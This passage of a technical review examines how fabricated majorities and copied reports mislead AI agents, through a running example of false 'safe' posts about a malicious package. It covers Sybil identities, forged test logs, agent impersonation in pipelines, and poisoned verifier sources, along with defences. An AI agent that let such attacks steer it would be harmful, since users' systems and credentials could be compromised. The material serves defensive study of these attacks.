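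Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested much newer models on a problem with an exact answer. Each prompt contained six reports on a yes-or-no question, three from each of two sources, and every report had a 65% chance of being right. The prompt also gave the source of each report and the correlation between reports from the same source, so Bayes' rule yields an exact probability to compare with the model's answer. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth three independent reports when their errors are unrelated, 1.70 at a correlation of 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6, and only one when they always agree. (The formula for the effective number of reports gives slightly higher values in between, 1.88 and 1.36.)

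Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within a tenth of a percentage point of the exact probability in all but three of their 5,952 answers. Other models did much worse. When three reports always agreed and should have counted as one, Claude Haiku 5.5 treated them as 2.9 independent reports, Qwen2.5 32B as 3.4, and Gemma 3 27B as 5.5. GPT-6 Luna mostly ignored the reports and repeated the starting probability in just over half of its answers.

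Shao and colleagues let the two successful models reason before answering but turned reasoning off for Haiku and Luna, so the gap may reflect that setting rather than the models themselves. The larger limitation for this attack is that the prompt gave the source of every report. The best models can evidently calculate how much dependent reports should count when told the sources, but this test doesn't show whether they would notice that five posts on a board come from one party.

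*Copies or Sources?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) also compares models with an exact Bayesian answer. As Shao and colleagues describe it, the restated reports range from plain copies, which should add nothing, to summaries written by a model, for which there is no exact answer. The study tried two defences in the prompt: statements about the sources and a rule for counting them. The statements could also weaken the effect of documents that really were distinct, but only by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds, which is equivalent to dividing the odds by at most 1.13.

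Evidence is mixed on whether models discount exact repetition more than rewording. Kawada and Kellis found that most of their models discounted exact repetitions more than the formula for a single message predicts. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted more claims after three wordings than after three identical copies, but Llama did the opposite. Opus and GPT-6.1 Sol treated a copy and a paraphrase almost identically when the prompt revealed that they shared a source. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) cites another experiment in which paraphrased repetition could persuade a model more than distinct supporting documents did. Rewording takes an attacker almost no effort, so a defence shouldn't rely on the model's reaction to identical text.

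Krishna and colleagues studied medical claims, where several articles often report the same clinical trial. They found that a model can identify that two articles share a trial and still count them as separate support. Like Kawada and Kellis, they tested these two steps in separate model calls, so the model's answer about the shared trial wasn't in its context when it weighed the articles.

### Telling a model to count each source once

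The easiest defence to add is a single sentence in the prompt. Shao and colleagues told each model to use only the earliest report from each source and count it once, and found that this instruction can do more harm than good.

| Model | Unrelated errors, no instruction | Unrelated errors, instruction | Reports always agree, no instruction | Reports always agree, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
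| Claude Opus 5.5 | under 1 | 21 | under 1 | under 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | under 1 | 21 | under 1 | under 1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12 | 21 | 18 | 3 |

*Typical distance from the exact probability in percentage points (root mean square), calculated from the results of Shao and colleagues. "Unrelated errors" and "always agree" describe reports from the same source.*

When reports from one source err independently, the instruction to count origins instead of messages discards two thirds of the evidence. Opus and GPT-6.1 Sol were not making the mistake the instruction is meant to correct, so following it exactly made them worse. Haiku had been overcounting reports that were effectively copies, and the instruction helped it a great deal in those cases.

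A gentler note stated that a copy adds nothing but that different reports from one source may add something. It did almost no harm to any of the four main models, but it gave Haiku less than a tenth of the benefit when reports always agreed. A developer therefore has to test an instruction like this on the model that will receive it. Taking the majority of each source's reports, instead of the earliest one, would more than halve the loss when errors are unrelated. It would also stop whoever posts first from deciding how the whole group is counted.

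### Tracing and grouping the reports

The more dependable approach is to sort the evidence before the deciding agent sees it:

1. Split each message into separate claims.
2. Trace each claim to the observation, test or document it came from.
3. Group the claims that share an origin.
4. Let each group count once.
5. Lower confidence when the origin is unknown.

The first step matters because one message can contain both supported and unsupported claims. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* describes a system that breaks a draft summary into its smallest claims, determines each source's position on every claim, and removes unreliable sources before rewriting the summary.

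On the package board, each post claims that the package installed cleanly and that it is safe. A real installation would support the first claim but not the second, because malicious code can install without errors. For the second claim, the agent needs evidence of testing, such as a log, a description of what the tester ran or a link to someone else's analysis. None of the posts include this, so the agent puts all five approvals into one group of unknown origin.

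How much this group should count depends on the chance that nobody tested anything. Take the testers from the earlier examples, who are right 70% of the time, and suppose there is an even chance that the approvals rest on no test and would have appeared anyway. The group then multiplies the odds that the package is safe by

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.7+0.5}{0.5\times 0.3+0.5}\approx 1.3$$

This raises a 50% probability to about 57%, compared with 98.6% if the agent treated the posts as five independent tests. If two posts had included genuine logs from separate tests and the other three had repeated them, there would be two groups, and the probability would be 84.5%.

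Metales and colleagues inserted claims into 15,084 real news articles and had the judge decide which claims another model should learn. To test the grouping and counting steps, they placed software between the news feed and the judge. The software linked reports into chains of copies and showed the judge only the earliest report from each chain.

| Claims | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
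|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, spread by reprints | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| False, reworded by a language model | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| False, reworded with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| False, from two liars who don't copy each other | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |
| True | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |

*Share of claims accepted, from the results of Metales and colleagues.*

These two judges had ignored the note about reprints, but removing the copies kept the copies from swaying them. The result in the first row is somewhat inflated, because the researchers had used the same detector to find those chains of reprints. The judges also read only the outlet's name and the sentence with the claim, whereas a deployed agent would read whole articles. Removing copies can't help much when a judge believes a single report, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

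Keeping only one message from each group can discard useful details. For example, a later post might repeat an approval but add that the package sends data to an unknown server. Krishna and colleagues point to the Cochrane Handbook, a guide to reviewing medical evidence, which calls for linking all reports of one study while keeping the useful information from each. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) describes a similar method for retrieved text, which removes copies within a group, keeps details found in only some records, and limits the group's total contribution.

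In their experiments, wrongly splitting a group added 10 to 33 percentage points to the evidence's effect on the models, and wrongly merging groups removed 9 to 32 points, even though the content stayed the same. An attacker who can influence the grouping can therefore gain about as much as one who can add posts.

### How search agents handle shared sources

Real search agents often cite several pages that share one origin. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 searches by Yuanbao, an assistant from the Chinese company Tencent. Every answer had passed Tencent's own correctness check, but in 85 of them (33.2%), the pages cited for a claim didn't trace back to at least two independent origins. One good source can be enough for a correct answer, but a reader who sees three citations would think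 the answer had more support than it did.

Zhao and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,160 searches around this problem. A judge receives the question, the retrieved pages and the cited answer, then applies up to six checks, stopping at the first failure. It checks whether the main claim cites a relevant page, whether at least two cited sources support the claim, and whether those sources trace to at least two independent origins. The remaining checks cover disagreement between sources, including whether the answer acknowledges it and how much weight it gives each side.

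| Judge | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, untrained | 38.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 52.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 41.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, maximum reasoning | 76.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, trained on this task | 83.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, maximum reasoning | 86.6% |

*Selected results of Zhao and colleagues.*

Training made a very small model almost as good as the best large one, with less than a sixth of the output length. Without training, more reasoning helped some models and hurt others. These scores cover the whole series of checks, so they don't separately measure how well models judge source independence. The benchmark leaves out the leading closed models because Zhao and colleagues had used Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 to validate the correct verdicts.

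When the trained 4B judge was used to reward a search agent for well-supported answers, the agent's average score rose from 2.83 to 4.19 out of 7, but much of the gain came from citing sources at all. Before training, 284 of 512 answers reached the independence check, and 43% of those failed it. After training, 488 reached it and 35% of those failed. Some of these failures were beyond the agent's control, because it couldn't search again and no honest answer can pass when all the supporting pages have one origin.

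### Why shared mistakes reveal copying

Two honest posters who both get the facts right will agree, so their agreement is only weak evidence of copying. If they make the same unusual mistake, that is much stronger evidence. Teachers use this reasoning when two exam papers contain the same strange wrong answer. In *Integrating conflicting data* (2009), Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava turned it into a database method for cases where websites disagree and some copy from others. *Data Fusion* (2015) sets out a Bayesian version.

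In a simplified case, suppose two sources are each right with probability $A$ and spread their mistakes evenly over $n$ wrong answers. Compare two hypotheses, that they work independently and that one of them copies a share $c$ of its answers from the other. A shared true answer and a shared false one multiply the odds of copying by

$$\text{true: }\;1-c+\frac{c}{A}\qquad\qquad \text{false: }\;1-c+\frac{c\,n}{1-A}$$

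With $A=0.7$, $n=10$ and $c=0.2$, a shared true answer multiplies the odds of copying by 1.09 and a shared mistake by about 7.5. Five shared true answers raise the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Each disagreement lowers the odds, here by a fifth. *Data Fusion* proves more generally that, when good-quality sources share a fixed number of answers, copying becomes more likely as more of those answers are false.

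The verdict "safe" is nearly useless for detecting a common origin because it has only one alternative. With $n=1$, even a shared mistake multiplies the odds by less than 1.5. Details are more revealing: if all five posts mention testing a release that never existed, they almost certainly have a common origin. The method works better on a long record than on a single post, so a board could compare what its accounts have claimed about many packages. The method requires knowing or estimating which answers are true, which is difficult when false posts outnumber honest ones.

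Shared mistakes are weaker evidence of copying among language models, because models often make the same mistakes without copying. In Kim and colleagues' smaller comparison, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time. At that rate, a shared mistake in the example multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.9. A detector that ignored this would wrongly flag many honest agents. But agents whose errors coincide that often shouldn't count as fully independent either, so grouping them may be partly right even when they haven't copied.

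### Attacks on the grouping

Rewording defeats software that looks for similar text. Metales and colleagues had three language models each rewrite 200 news articles, and their text detector linked none of the 600 rewrites to the originals. They then compared content by measuring what share of a later report's names, numbers, dates and quotations didn't appear in the earlier one. If that share was below 40%, they treated the later report as a copy. This method caught between 81% and 91% of the rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports.

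Journalists' own rewrites are harder to detect. When two articles drew on the same wire story or press release, the content test recognised only 17% of the pairs, because the later article usually had its own names and figures. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) reports a related failure: the results of a method for removing duplicates depended heavily on wording and barely on whether the reports had the same origin.

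An attacker also benefits from sending more copies. If a detector catches each copy 92% of the time and its misses are independent, at least one of ten copies leaks through with probability $1-0.92^{10}$, or 57%, and a copy that leaks through looks like a second source. In Metales and colleagues' generated examples, the misses were concentrated on a few articles, which made leaks less common. Even so, accepting any claim that appears to have two origins would be unwise, because that rule accepted 45% of the false claims when the rewrites contained invented details.

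Invented origins are a more serious problem. If the package board asks for test logs, the attacker can write five with different machines, dates and results. The content test would treat each log as new information. In the earlier table, added details more than doubled the share of reworded lies that phi4 accepted. Two liars who make up their evidence separately leave no copying to detect, and the rule requiring two origins accepted 99% of their claims. An origin should raise confidence only to the extent that someone can check it, so a log that anyone could have typed belongs in the unknown group.

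Tracing is also weak against a selection of true posts like those in *Lying with Truths*. Splitting messages into claims helps a little. In the Charlie Hebdo example, the false conclusion would have no reported origin even though every fragment had one. An agent could flag the conclusion as its own inference and lower its confidence. But useful conclusions often combine several reports too, so the agent couldn't reject every conclusion it infers. Nobody seems to have tested this version of the defence.

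### Merging reports that should stay separate

Five honest testers may post nearly the same sentence because they all found the same thing. A method that groups messages by similarity will then treat good evidence as copying, and the risk is greatest for short messages. News reports of one event tend to quote different witnesses, but "installed cleanly, no problems" contains nothing to tell two testers apart. Asking each tester for details of the test would help honest testers show that they worked independently, but it would also encourage attackers to forge such details.

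The harm from wrong merges depends on the judge. When Metales and colleagues raised the chance of wrongly merging independent reports from 5% to 30% in a simulation, the share of true claims that phi4 accepted fell from 49% to 42%, while its acceptance of copied lies stayed the same. On the real articles, only 1.2% of independent chains were wrongly merged, but Llama's acceptance of true claims still fell by 10 percentage points, because repetition had made it more likely to accept true claims as well as false ones.

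Reports can also draw on the same document without being copies of each other. If five agents each read the package's source code and look for malicious functions, one may catch something that another overlooked. Their agreement is some evidence that they read the code correctly, though it can't reveal a problem that isn't in that code. Agreement adds less when the agents are more alike. Bara found that errors in repeated extractions from the same material remained substantially correlated, so five runs of one model should probably count for more than one reading but far fewer than five.

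For the package, merging too many posts is usually the less harmful mistake. The agent may have to run another test or ask its user a question, while counting one attacker as five testers could expose the company's passwords. Merging is riskier when the honest posts are warnings, because an attacker could repost a genuine warning under several names to make it look like a copying campaign. A model that reacts to signs of copying as Gemini 2.5 Pro did might then dismiss the warning. Repeated warnings should therefore still count as one warning after grouping.

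## Making false identities costly

An attacker who wants five invented test logs to look independent must post them from five accounts that seem to belong to different testers. If the board's records showed that one party ran all five accounts, an agent could count the logs as one report without judging whether any of them was genuine. But it is hard to show that two accounts belong to different parties.

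### Why accounts can't prove that they are separate

Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, studied networks whose members know each other only through messages. He distinguished between entities, the parties that actually exist, and identities, the names they appear under. Without a trusted authority, two identities can prove directly that they are separate only by doing something that a single party could not, such as solving two hard computing puzzles in the time one machine needs for one. Douceur proved four limits on this kind of test:

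- The weakest honest member has to be able to pass. An attacker with 1,000 times that member's resources can therefore pass as 1,000 identities.
- Everyone has to take the test at the same time. Otherwise, the attacker can pass under one name, then reuse the same machine to pass under the next, without limit.
- Vouching doesn't solve the problem. If three established members can admit a newcomer, an attacker who gets three identities accepted can admit any number of others.
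- Honest members have to coordinate when they test newcomers. If 100 of them test at different times and five vouchers are enough, even the weakest attacker can show a different identity to each of 20 groups of five and end up with 20 accepted identities.

Douceur concluded that large networks can't realistically meet the conditions for safety. All members would need nearly equal resources, every member would have to test all the others at the same time, and each newcomer would need more members to vouch for it than there are faulty members in the system. Cryptographic keys don't help because, although an identity based on a key is hard to forge, anyone can make more keys.

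Douceur's paper opens with the remark that people can have as many electronic personas as they have time and energy to create. That limit almost disappears for agents. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, assume that an attacker can copy models and register valid identities at negligible cost. A single running model can even write the posts for twenty personas in turn. Puzzles meant to keep out automated accounts are little use on a board for agents, because the honest posters are automated too.

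### Registering agents and their owners

The obvious remedy is to add the missing authority. *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which people register themselves and then their agents with a central service called the Provider. Each agent gets an identifier tied to its owner and device, and the Provider signs the agent's record. Owners also set rules for which agents may contact theirs.

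This stops an attacker from registering an agent under someone else's name, as long as nobody steals that person's credentials, but attackers can still register many agents under their own names. The system also relies on an outside identity service to confirm that each user is human, which is a weaker check than confirming that the same human hasn't registered before.

*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ties the agent more closely to a verified person. The owner passes an identity check and records the result on a blockchain, a public ledger that nobody can secretly edit. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, keeps the owner's details private. The owner then registers each agent in a record that links to the owner's own record. When the agent deals with others, it proves that it is running the registered program, and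 a biometric check confirms that its owner is operating it.

The result is strong evidence about who is responsible for an agent and what program it runs. But one owner can still register many agents, and proof that a verified person is behind each account doesn't show that they are different people. The credential issuer has to ensure that they are. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that although Douceur's result favours a trusted authority, he gave no method for ensuring that the authority assigns each party only one identity.

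### One vote for each owner

Owner records help against a fabricated majority when the board counts owners instead of agents. Suppose six owners each have one agent that tests the package, finds the malicious code and posts a warning. The attacker has one verified identity and twenty agents that all post approvals. The deciding agent treats every vote it counts as an independent test that is right 70% of the time.

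| What the deciding agent counts | Approvals | Warnings | Apparent probability that the package is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent | 20 | 6 | over 99.99% |
| Every owner | 1 | 6 | 1.4% |
| Every owner, after the attacker rents six unused accounts | 7 | 6 | 70% |
| Every owner, after the attacker instead takes over three of the six accounts that posted warnings | 4 | 3 | 70% |

*Calculated from even prior odds.*

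Counting owners instead of agents completely stops the attack by the twenty agents, but the attack works again if the attacker uses real accounts. Taking over an account that posted a warning helps the attacker twice as much as renting an unused one, because it removes a warning as well as adding an approval.

If $H$ honest owners post warnings and an unused account rents for $c$, an attacker must spend at least $Hc$ to build a false majority from rented accounts. At $50 an account, outvoting six owners costs $300, which is very little if the attack yields a company's passwords. Outvoting the one or two honest owners who have tested an obscure package costs even less. Owner counting therefore protects best when many honest owners report.

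Verification also lets an agent give more weight to agreement. If a malicious package has a 10% chance of being reviewed by a fabricated panel, unanimous approval can multiply the odds that a package is safe by at most 10. If verification cuts that chance to 1%, the limit rises to 100.

Giving each owner one vote penalizes honest owners with several agents, because a company whose twenty agents ran twenty different tests still gets only one vote. The board could divide that vote among the agents, so that twelve approvals and eight warnings count as 0.6 and 0.4. This preserves their disagreement but still discards much of the evidence from the separate tests. On Moltbook, where owners had an average of 88 agents each, counting agents would have given the average owner 88 votes instead of one.

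### Reputation that extra identities can't raise

A board that can't verify owners could give more weight to accounts with good records. But Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric reputation system can be Sybil-proof. A system is symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of ratings and not on who the members are. An attacker could therefore build a replica of the whole network out of false identities, and the replica of the most trusted member would get the same score as the real one.

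Asymmetric systems avoid this by starting from someone the reader already trusts. For example, a maximum-flow system scores each account by how much trust can flow to it from the reader, like water through pipes. But Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) point out in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that Cheng and Friedman's definitions concern the score of each false identity, not their combined score.

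The outcome of a vote depends on the accounts' combined scores. Suppose five units of trust can reach the attacker, who passes all five on to each of twenty false identities. The system scores each account separately, so each gets a score of 5. No false identity scores higher than the attacker, which satisfies the definition, but the 21 accounts have a combined 105 units in the vote. The board can prevent this by making all 21 votes share the same five units. The attacker's influence then depends on how much honest members trust it, and adding accounts doesn't increase it.

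Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, proposes a reputation system for a knowledge base that agents maintain together. New agents have a small fixed weight $w_{\min}$, and Johnson argues that the influence an attacker gains from $m$ false identities is at most proportional to $m \cdot w_{\min}$. This limits how much each identity adds, but the total can still grow with the number of identities. If a newcomer's weight is 0.05 and a trusted agent's is 1, twenty false identities have the same weight as one trusted agent, and a thousand have the same weight as fifty. Johnson acknowledges the problem and recommends limits on how fast anyone can create identities, registration costs for the people who run agents, and monitoring for suspicious patterns.

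The bound also covers the less dangerous stage of the attack, when the accounts are still newcomers. Under Johnson's rules, newcomers can't review anything, and agents that earn promotion get a larger weight and the right to review. Earning promotion for many accounts takes work, but one model could write small, accurate contributions for hundreds of them.

Johnson tested the system in a simulation with 100 agents. Removing reputation weighting lowered the share of accepted entries that were good from 82.6% to 79.4% in a population with 10% malicious agents, and from 80.7% to 73.8% in a harsher one with 20%. These results support using reputation against dishonest voters, but they provide little evidence about false identities because attackers could not add agents to the fixed population.

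A good record can also mislead when it comes from a different kind of work. In *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, Xia and Wang (2026) studied systems that assign tasks to agents and use an agent's record in one skill to estimate its ability in related ones. In their test, an attacker with a perfect record in an easy skill and none in the target skill received the assignments. The average gap in competence between the chosen agent and the best available one rose from 0 to 0.94 on a scale up to 1. Ignoring records in other skills when an agent had none in the target skill limited the attack but didn't eliminate it. On the package board, an account that has accurately reviewed a hundred font packages shouldn't get much credit for its opinion on a package that handles passwords.

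Reputation works better when it belongs to a verified owner. If identities are easy to create, an attacker can abandon an account with a bad record and open a new one, but a verified owner's bad record would follow them to their next agent.

### Agents known only by their place in a workflow

Inside one company, Douceur's result is much less of an obstacle, because the operator can act as the trusted authority. Many systems may not use that advantage. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) argues that current software often identifies an agent only by its position in the workflow. When the software retries a failed step, it accepts whatever process answers at that position as the original agent.

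The researchers examined 147 recorded runs on two benchmarks, GAIA and SWE-Bench Lite, and found the identity gap in 77 of them (52.4%). In 45 runs, an agent repeated a tool call after an error without checking that the same endpoint had answered.

These figures measure how often an attack would have been possible, since nobody replaced an agent in any of the runs. The gap appeared in 83.9% of the SWE-Bench runs and 44.0% of the GAIA runs. The SWE-Bench system had only one agent, so about a third of the 77 cases can't involve one agent impersonating another, although a false tool response could still cause harm. The runs also came from benchmark tasks, so 52.4% isn't an estimate of how common the gap is in companies.

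Bappy and colleagues then simulated the attack in a workflow with ten agents. They replaced up to two of three agents working in parallel, and counted the attack as successful when later agents accepted the false material and passed it on. The success rate was between 76% and 78% for GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5. The workflow had no identity check, so the rate mostly measures how often later agents failed to notice bad content. Review agents caught some of the bad content, and final accuracy fell less than under the other attacks they tested.

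The exact rates may be unreliable because the paper's numbers are inconsistent. Twenty tasks, three variants, four attacks and three models make 720 runs, but the paper reports 1,080. It also calls prompt injection the most effective attack while reporting the lowest success rates for it.

A simple fix is for the operator to give each agent its own cryptographic key and reject any message without a valid signature. This would stop an outside process from impersonating an agent, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who controls the real agent and can use its key.

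### Privacy, gatekeepers and stolen accounts

To count an owner once, a board has to detect when two agents have the same owner, so owners inevitably lose some privacy. Syros and colleagues accept that their Provider may observe information about agents and their traffic patterns. Lin and colleagues hide the owner's personal details, but anyone can look up which agents share an owner. This could discourage useful posts, such as a warning from someone who works for the company that made the package. A less intrusive design would give each owner a different pseudonym for every vote, so the board could detect duplicates within a vote without linking the owner's activity across votes.

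The authority also gains power over who can speak. It could refuse to register a critic, or exclude people who lack the right documents. A corrupt authority could create a false majority itself. Ramil and colleagues argue that a central registrar is poorly suited to agents that people copy and retire very quickly across platforms that don't trust each other. They prefer identifiers that agents generate themselves, with a separate link to a responsible human. But these identifiers alone are as easy to multiply as Douceur's keys, so the link to a human would have to limit their number. Using several authorities reduces the power of each, but an attacker who registers once with each of five gets five votes unless the authorities compare records.

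Stolen credentials undermine registration differently, because the Provider's records remain correct while someone else uses the account. A biometric check makes a stolen password less useful, but it does little against account rental, since the real owner can pass the check and hand over control. An attacker may not need credentials if a malicious web page can take over an honest agent that is already logged in. Syros and colleagues limit the damage with access tokens that expire, but an attacker needs to send only one message to give a false approval, and can do so before the token expires.

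### Different owners can make the same mistake

Even perfect identity checks would show only that the votes come from different parties. Six honest owners may all use the same model and miss the same malicious function, or their agents may all rely on one faulty security report. Johnson makes the same point about agents that share a model, and the proposed system doesn't require different models. Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families but were worth only about two independent votes.

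Counting owners and tracing origins each catch some cases the other misses. If one owner's five agents post five invented test logs, tracing may find five origins, but counting owners finds only one. If five owners repeat one log, tracing shows that it has a single origin. A cautious agent could therefore count two approvals separately only when both the owner and the origin differ. An attacker would then need several real accounts and a different invented test for each, which is harder but still possible. The rule can't detect a blind spot that the models share, so six approvals that pass both checks may still be much weaker evidence than six independent tests.

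## Checking claims and combining answers safely

An agent that can't establish whether its sources are independent can still check the package itself, or limit how far any group of sources can move its answer. With either defence, an agent that resists a false majority may also keep a wrong answer when honest peers are right. Hussain and Nielbo (2026) therefore measure two rates in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*. Resistance is the share of its correct answers that a model keeps when peers unanimously give a wrong one. Receptivity is the share of its wrong answers that it corrects when peers unanimously give the right one. Both rates are needed because a stubborn agent can score as high on resistance as a careful one.

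### Answering before reading

The easiest precaution is to have the agent record its own answer before it sees anyone else's. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, tested this order on four small open models and 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered alone, then read the answers of six invented peers and answered again, with its first answer still in the conversation.

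| Model | Right answers abandoned, all six peers wrong | Wrong answers corrected, all six peers right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.5% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.6% | 59.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 61.3% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 18.4% | 5.0% |
| All four | 62.9% | 51.5% |

*Results of Qu and colleagues, for peers without authority labels.*

Recording an answer didn't make these models keep it. Gemma hardly ever accepted a wrong answer from its peers, but it hardly ever accepted a correction either (last column), so its resistance doesn't make it the safest of the four. Qwen adopted whatever answer six peers gave.

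The claim in the paper's title is probably overstated. Compared with a mixed group, six wrong peers raised the rate of abandoned answers by 47 points, while six right peers raised the rate of corrections by only 19. But three members of the mixed group already gave the right answer, and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so switching to six right peers was a much smaller change than switching to six wrong ones. Qu and colleagues also point out that questions a model gets wrong on its own are likely to be harder.

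The recorded answer is more useful to the software around the agent. If the agent first answers "don't install" and changes its mind after reading the board, the software can hold the installation until the agent gives a reason that can be checked without relying on the agent, such as a test result. Leaving that judgement to the model seems to achieve little. Hussain and Nielbo prompted models to leave their own answer only for a reason they could name, and to favour neither the majority nor their earlier view. Like the other prompts they tried, this made models better at rejecting wrong peers but worse at accepting right ones.

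An agent's first answer is also worth defending only if the agent has good grounds for it. Hussain and Nielbo looked separately at answers that models had kept against one wrong peer, which are less likely to be lucky guesses. Four unanimous peers still overturned 14.7% of these answers on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. An agent that has never seen the package has even less to go on. It should say that it doesn't know yet, and the software should respond by running a check.

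### Checking the claim itself

A check adds evidence that the attacker's posts don't affect. The agent could read the package's code, run it on an isolated machine that holds no passwords, or look for a security notice from its maintainers. Suppose a test flags 90% of malicious packages and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. In the earlier example with a 10% chance of a fabricated panel, five approvals left the package with a 71% probability of being safe. If the test then flags it, that probability drops to 21%, so one test outweighs all five posts. The test result has to determine whether the package is installed, though, because models often use answers they have rejected in a separate check.

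In *Many-to-One Adversarial Consensus*, Bashir, Han and Shamszaman (2025) tested a verifier, an agent that checks the decision, against a fabricated majority. An AI doctor had to name the right medication and dose for a common disease. Before it answered, several assistants recommended the same wrong drug, citing vague safety concerns and updated protocols. The main test used 50 questions and four assistants, mostly with Llama 3.3 70B.

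| Doctor | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule: accept what more than three assistants agree on | 100% | 0% |
| Model told to respect the majority | 98% | 2% |
| Model with no instruction about the majority | 98% | 2% |
| Model told to respect the majority, plus a verifier | 0% | 100% |

The first row is not evidence about language models, because a rule that copies the assistants will always copy four lying ones. The third row is also weaker evidence than it looks. Bashir and colleagues counted any answer that differed from the reference as a successful attack, even if only the dose was wrong, and this doctor often named the right drug with the wrong dose. They report no results for a doctor without assistants, so many of these errors might have occurred anyway.

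In a smaller trial, which also included Grok 4 Fast, the doctor instructed to respect the majority withstood two assistants but gave way to four or six, which suggests that the number of assistants mattered. The doctor with no such instruction failed even with two, so its errors may have had little to do with how many assistants there were. Bashir and colleagues also conclude that uncoordinated wrong advice rarely misled the doctor, but they give no figures.

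The verifier scored perfectly because it relied on the same reference answers that the researchers used for scoring. ChatGPT had generated the question-and-answer pairs. Any verifier that has the answer key and can overrule the doctor will score 100%. The experiment shows that a verifier with a trusted reference can reject a false majority's answer if it makes the final decision. It doesn't test whether an AI verifier can find the right guideline and apply it to a patient, which Bashir and colleagues leave for future work.

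A verifier that has to search for its reference may read the same poisoned sources as the agent it checks. Let $v$ be the chance that it misses a false claim when its sources are clean, and $s$ the chance that the attacker controls those sources, in which case it misses the claim every time. The false claim then survives with probability

$$s+(1-s)\,v$$

With $v=0.1$ and $s=0.5$, 55% of false claims get through. Improving the verifier's model can't bring that figure below $s$. The judge in Hu and colleagues' study had this weakness because it read the same feed as the analysts. A verifier therefore needs a source that the attacker can't write to, such as the package's own code or a guideline the hospital saved in advance. It should preferably also run on a different model, since two copies of one model may overlook the same malicious function.

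Checks also take time, and false claims can spread from agent to agent before a verifier responds. *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (Itkin, 2026) models this spread. If every agent that accepts a claim passes it to two others in the next round, the claim reaches 15 agents within three rounds, and the correction then has to reach all of them. An operator can limit the damage by delaying any action that is hard to undo until the check finishes.

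Checking is still worth the time when a panel already agrees. *The Consistency Illusion* (2026) found that agents debating medical questions didn't necessarily share the reasoning behind the same answer. Debate reduced the detectable contradictions between agents but also lowered their semantic similarity. Different reasons for one answer can strengthen it if they are sound, but somebody has to check them, because the shared answer doesn't show that they are.

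### Voting on first answers

If a panel votes on the answers its members gave before any debate, a compromised member can vote but can't persuade the others. Its vote can still make the panel less accurate than a single honest member. If an attacker controls one of the five independent testers from the jury example and always votes for the wrong answer, the majority is right only when at least three of the four honest testers are. The majority's accuracy falls from 83.7% to 65%, compared with 70% for a single honest tester.

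A larger panel dilutes the attacker's vote. With ten honest agents and one attacker, the majority is right 85% of the time, compared with 92.2% for eleven honest agents. These figures assume that honest errors are independent, which is far from true for language models, and that the attacker can't add votes. The panel also loses whatever its members would have learned from one another, and that loss may outweigh the protection if honest members often correct each other's mistakes.

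### Isolating each source

The same idea works for web pages and posts. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposed RobustRAG for systems in which a model answers from passages that a search tool retrieves. The software divides the passages into groups and asks the model for an answer from each group alone. It then combines the answers in a way that limits each group's influence. One version counts how many answers contain each keyword and gives the model only the frequent keywords for its final reply. The other builds the reply one word at a time by combining the model's next-word predictions from each group.

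Isolating passages stops a malicious one from affecting how the model reads the honest ones. If the model answers from each of ten passages separately, one malicious passage can corrupt one of the ten answers. If the software groups the passages in pairs, the model can combine facts from two of them, but three malicious passages in different pairs can corrupt three of the five answers.

For some questions, Xiang and colleagues could prove that RobustRAG would answer correctly even if an attacker knew the whole defence and added up to a set number of passages. On a test about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack and had this guarantee for 38% of questions. An ordinary system answered 69% correctly and had no guarantee. RobustRAG cut the success rate of two known types of attack from over 90% to about 10%. The models tested were small or are now old,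 and the experiments focused on one malicious passage among ten.

The guarantee can hold only if useful honest passages outnumber malicious ones. A fabricated majority in the search results violates this condition. On the package board, isolating each post would turn five false approvals into five separate conclusions that the package is safe. The software would have to group the posts by origin and then isolate each group, which would leave the attacker with one conclusion instead of five.

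Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, describe a cheaper successor that doesn't need a separate answer from each group. Their software forms every possible subset of $n$ passages from the $K$ retrieved ones and represents each subset as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. It finds the smallest ball that contains more than half of the points, and gives the model a weighted average of the passages at its centre. The method needs most subsets to be free of the attacker's $\varepsilon$ passages:

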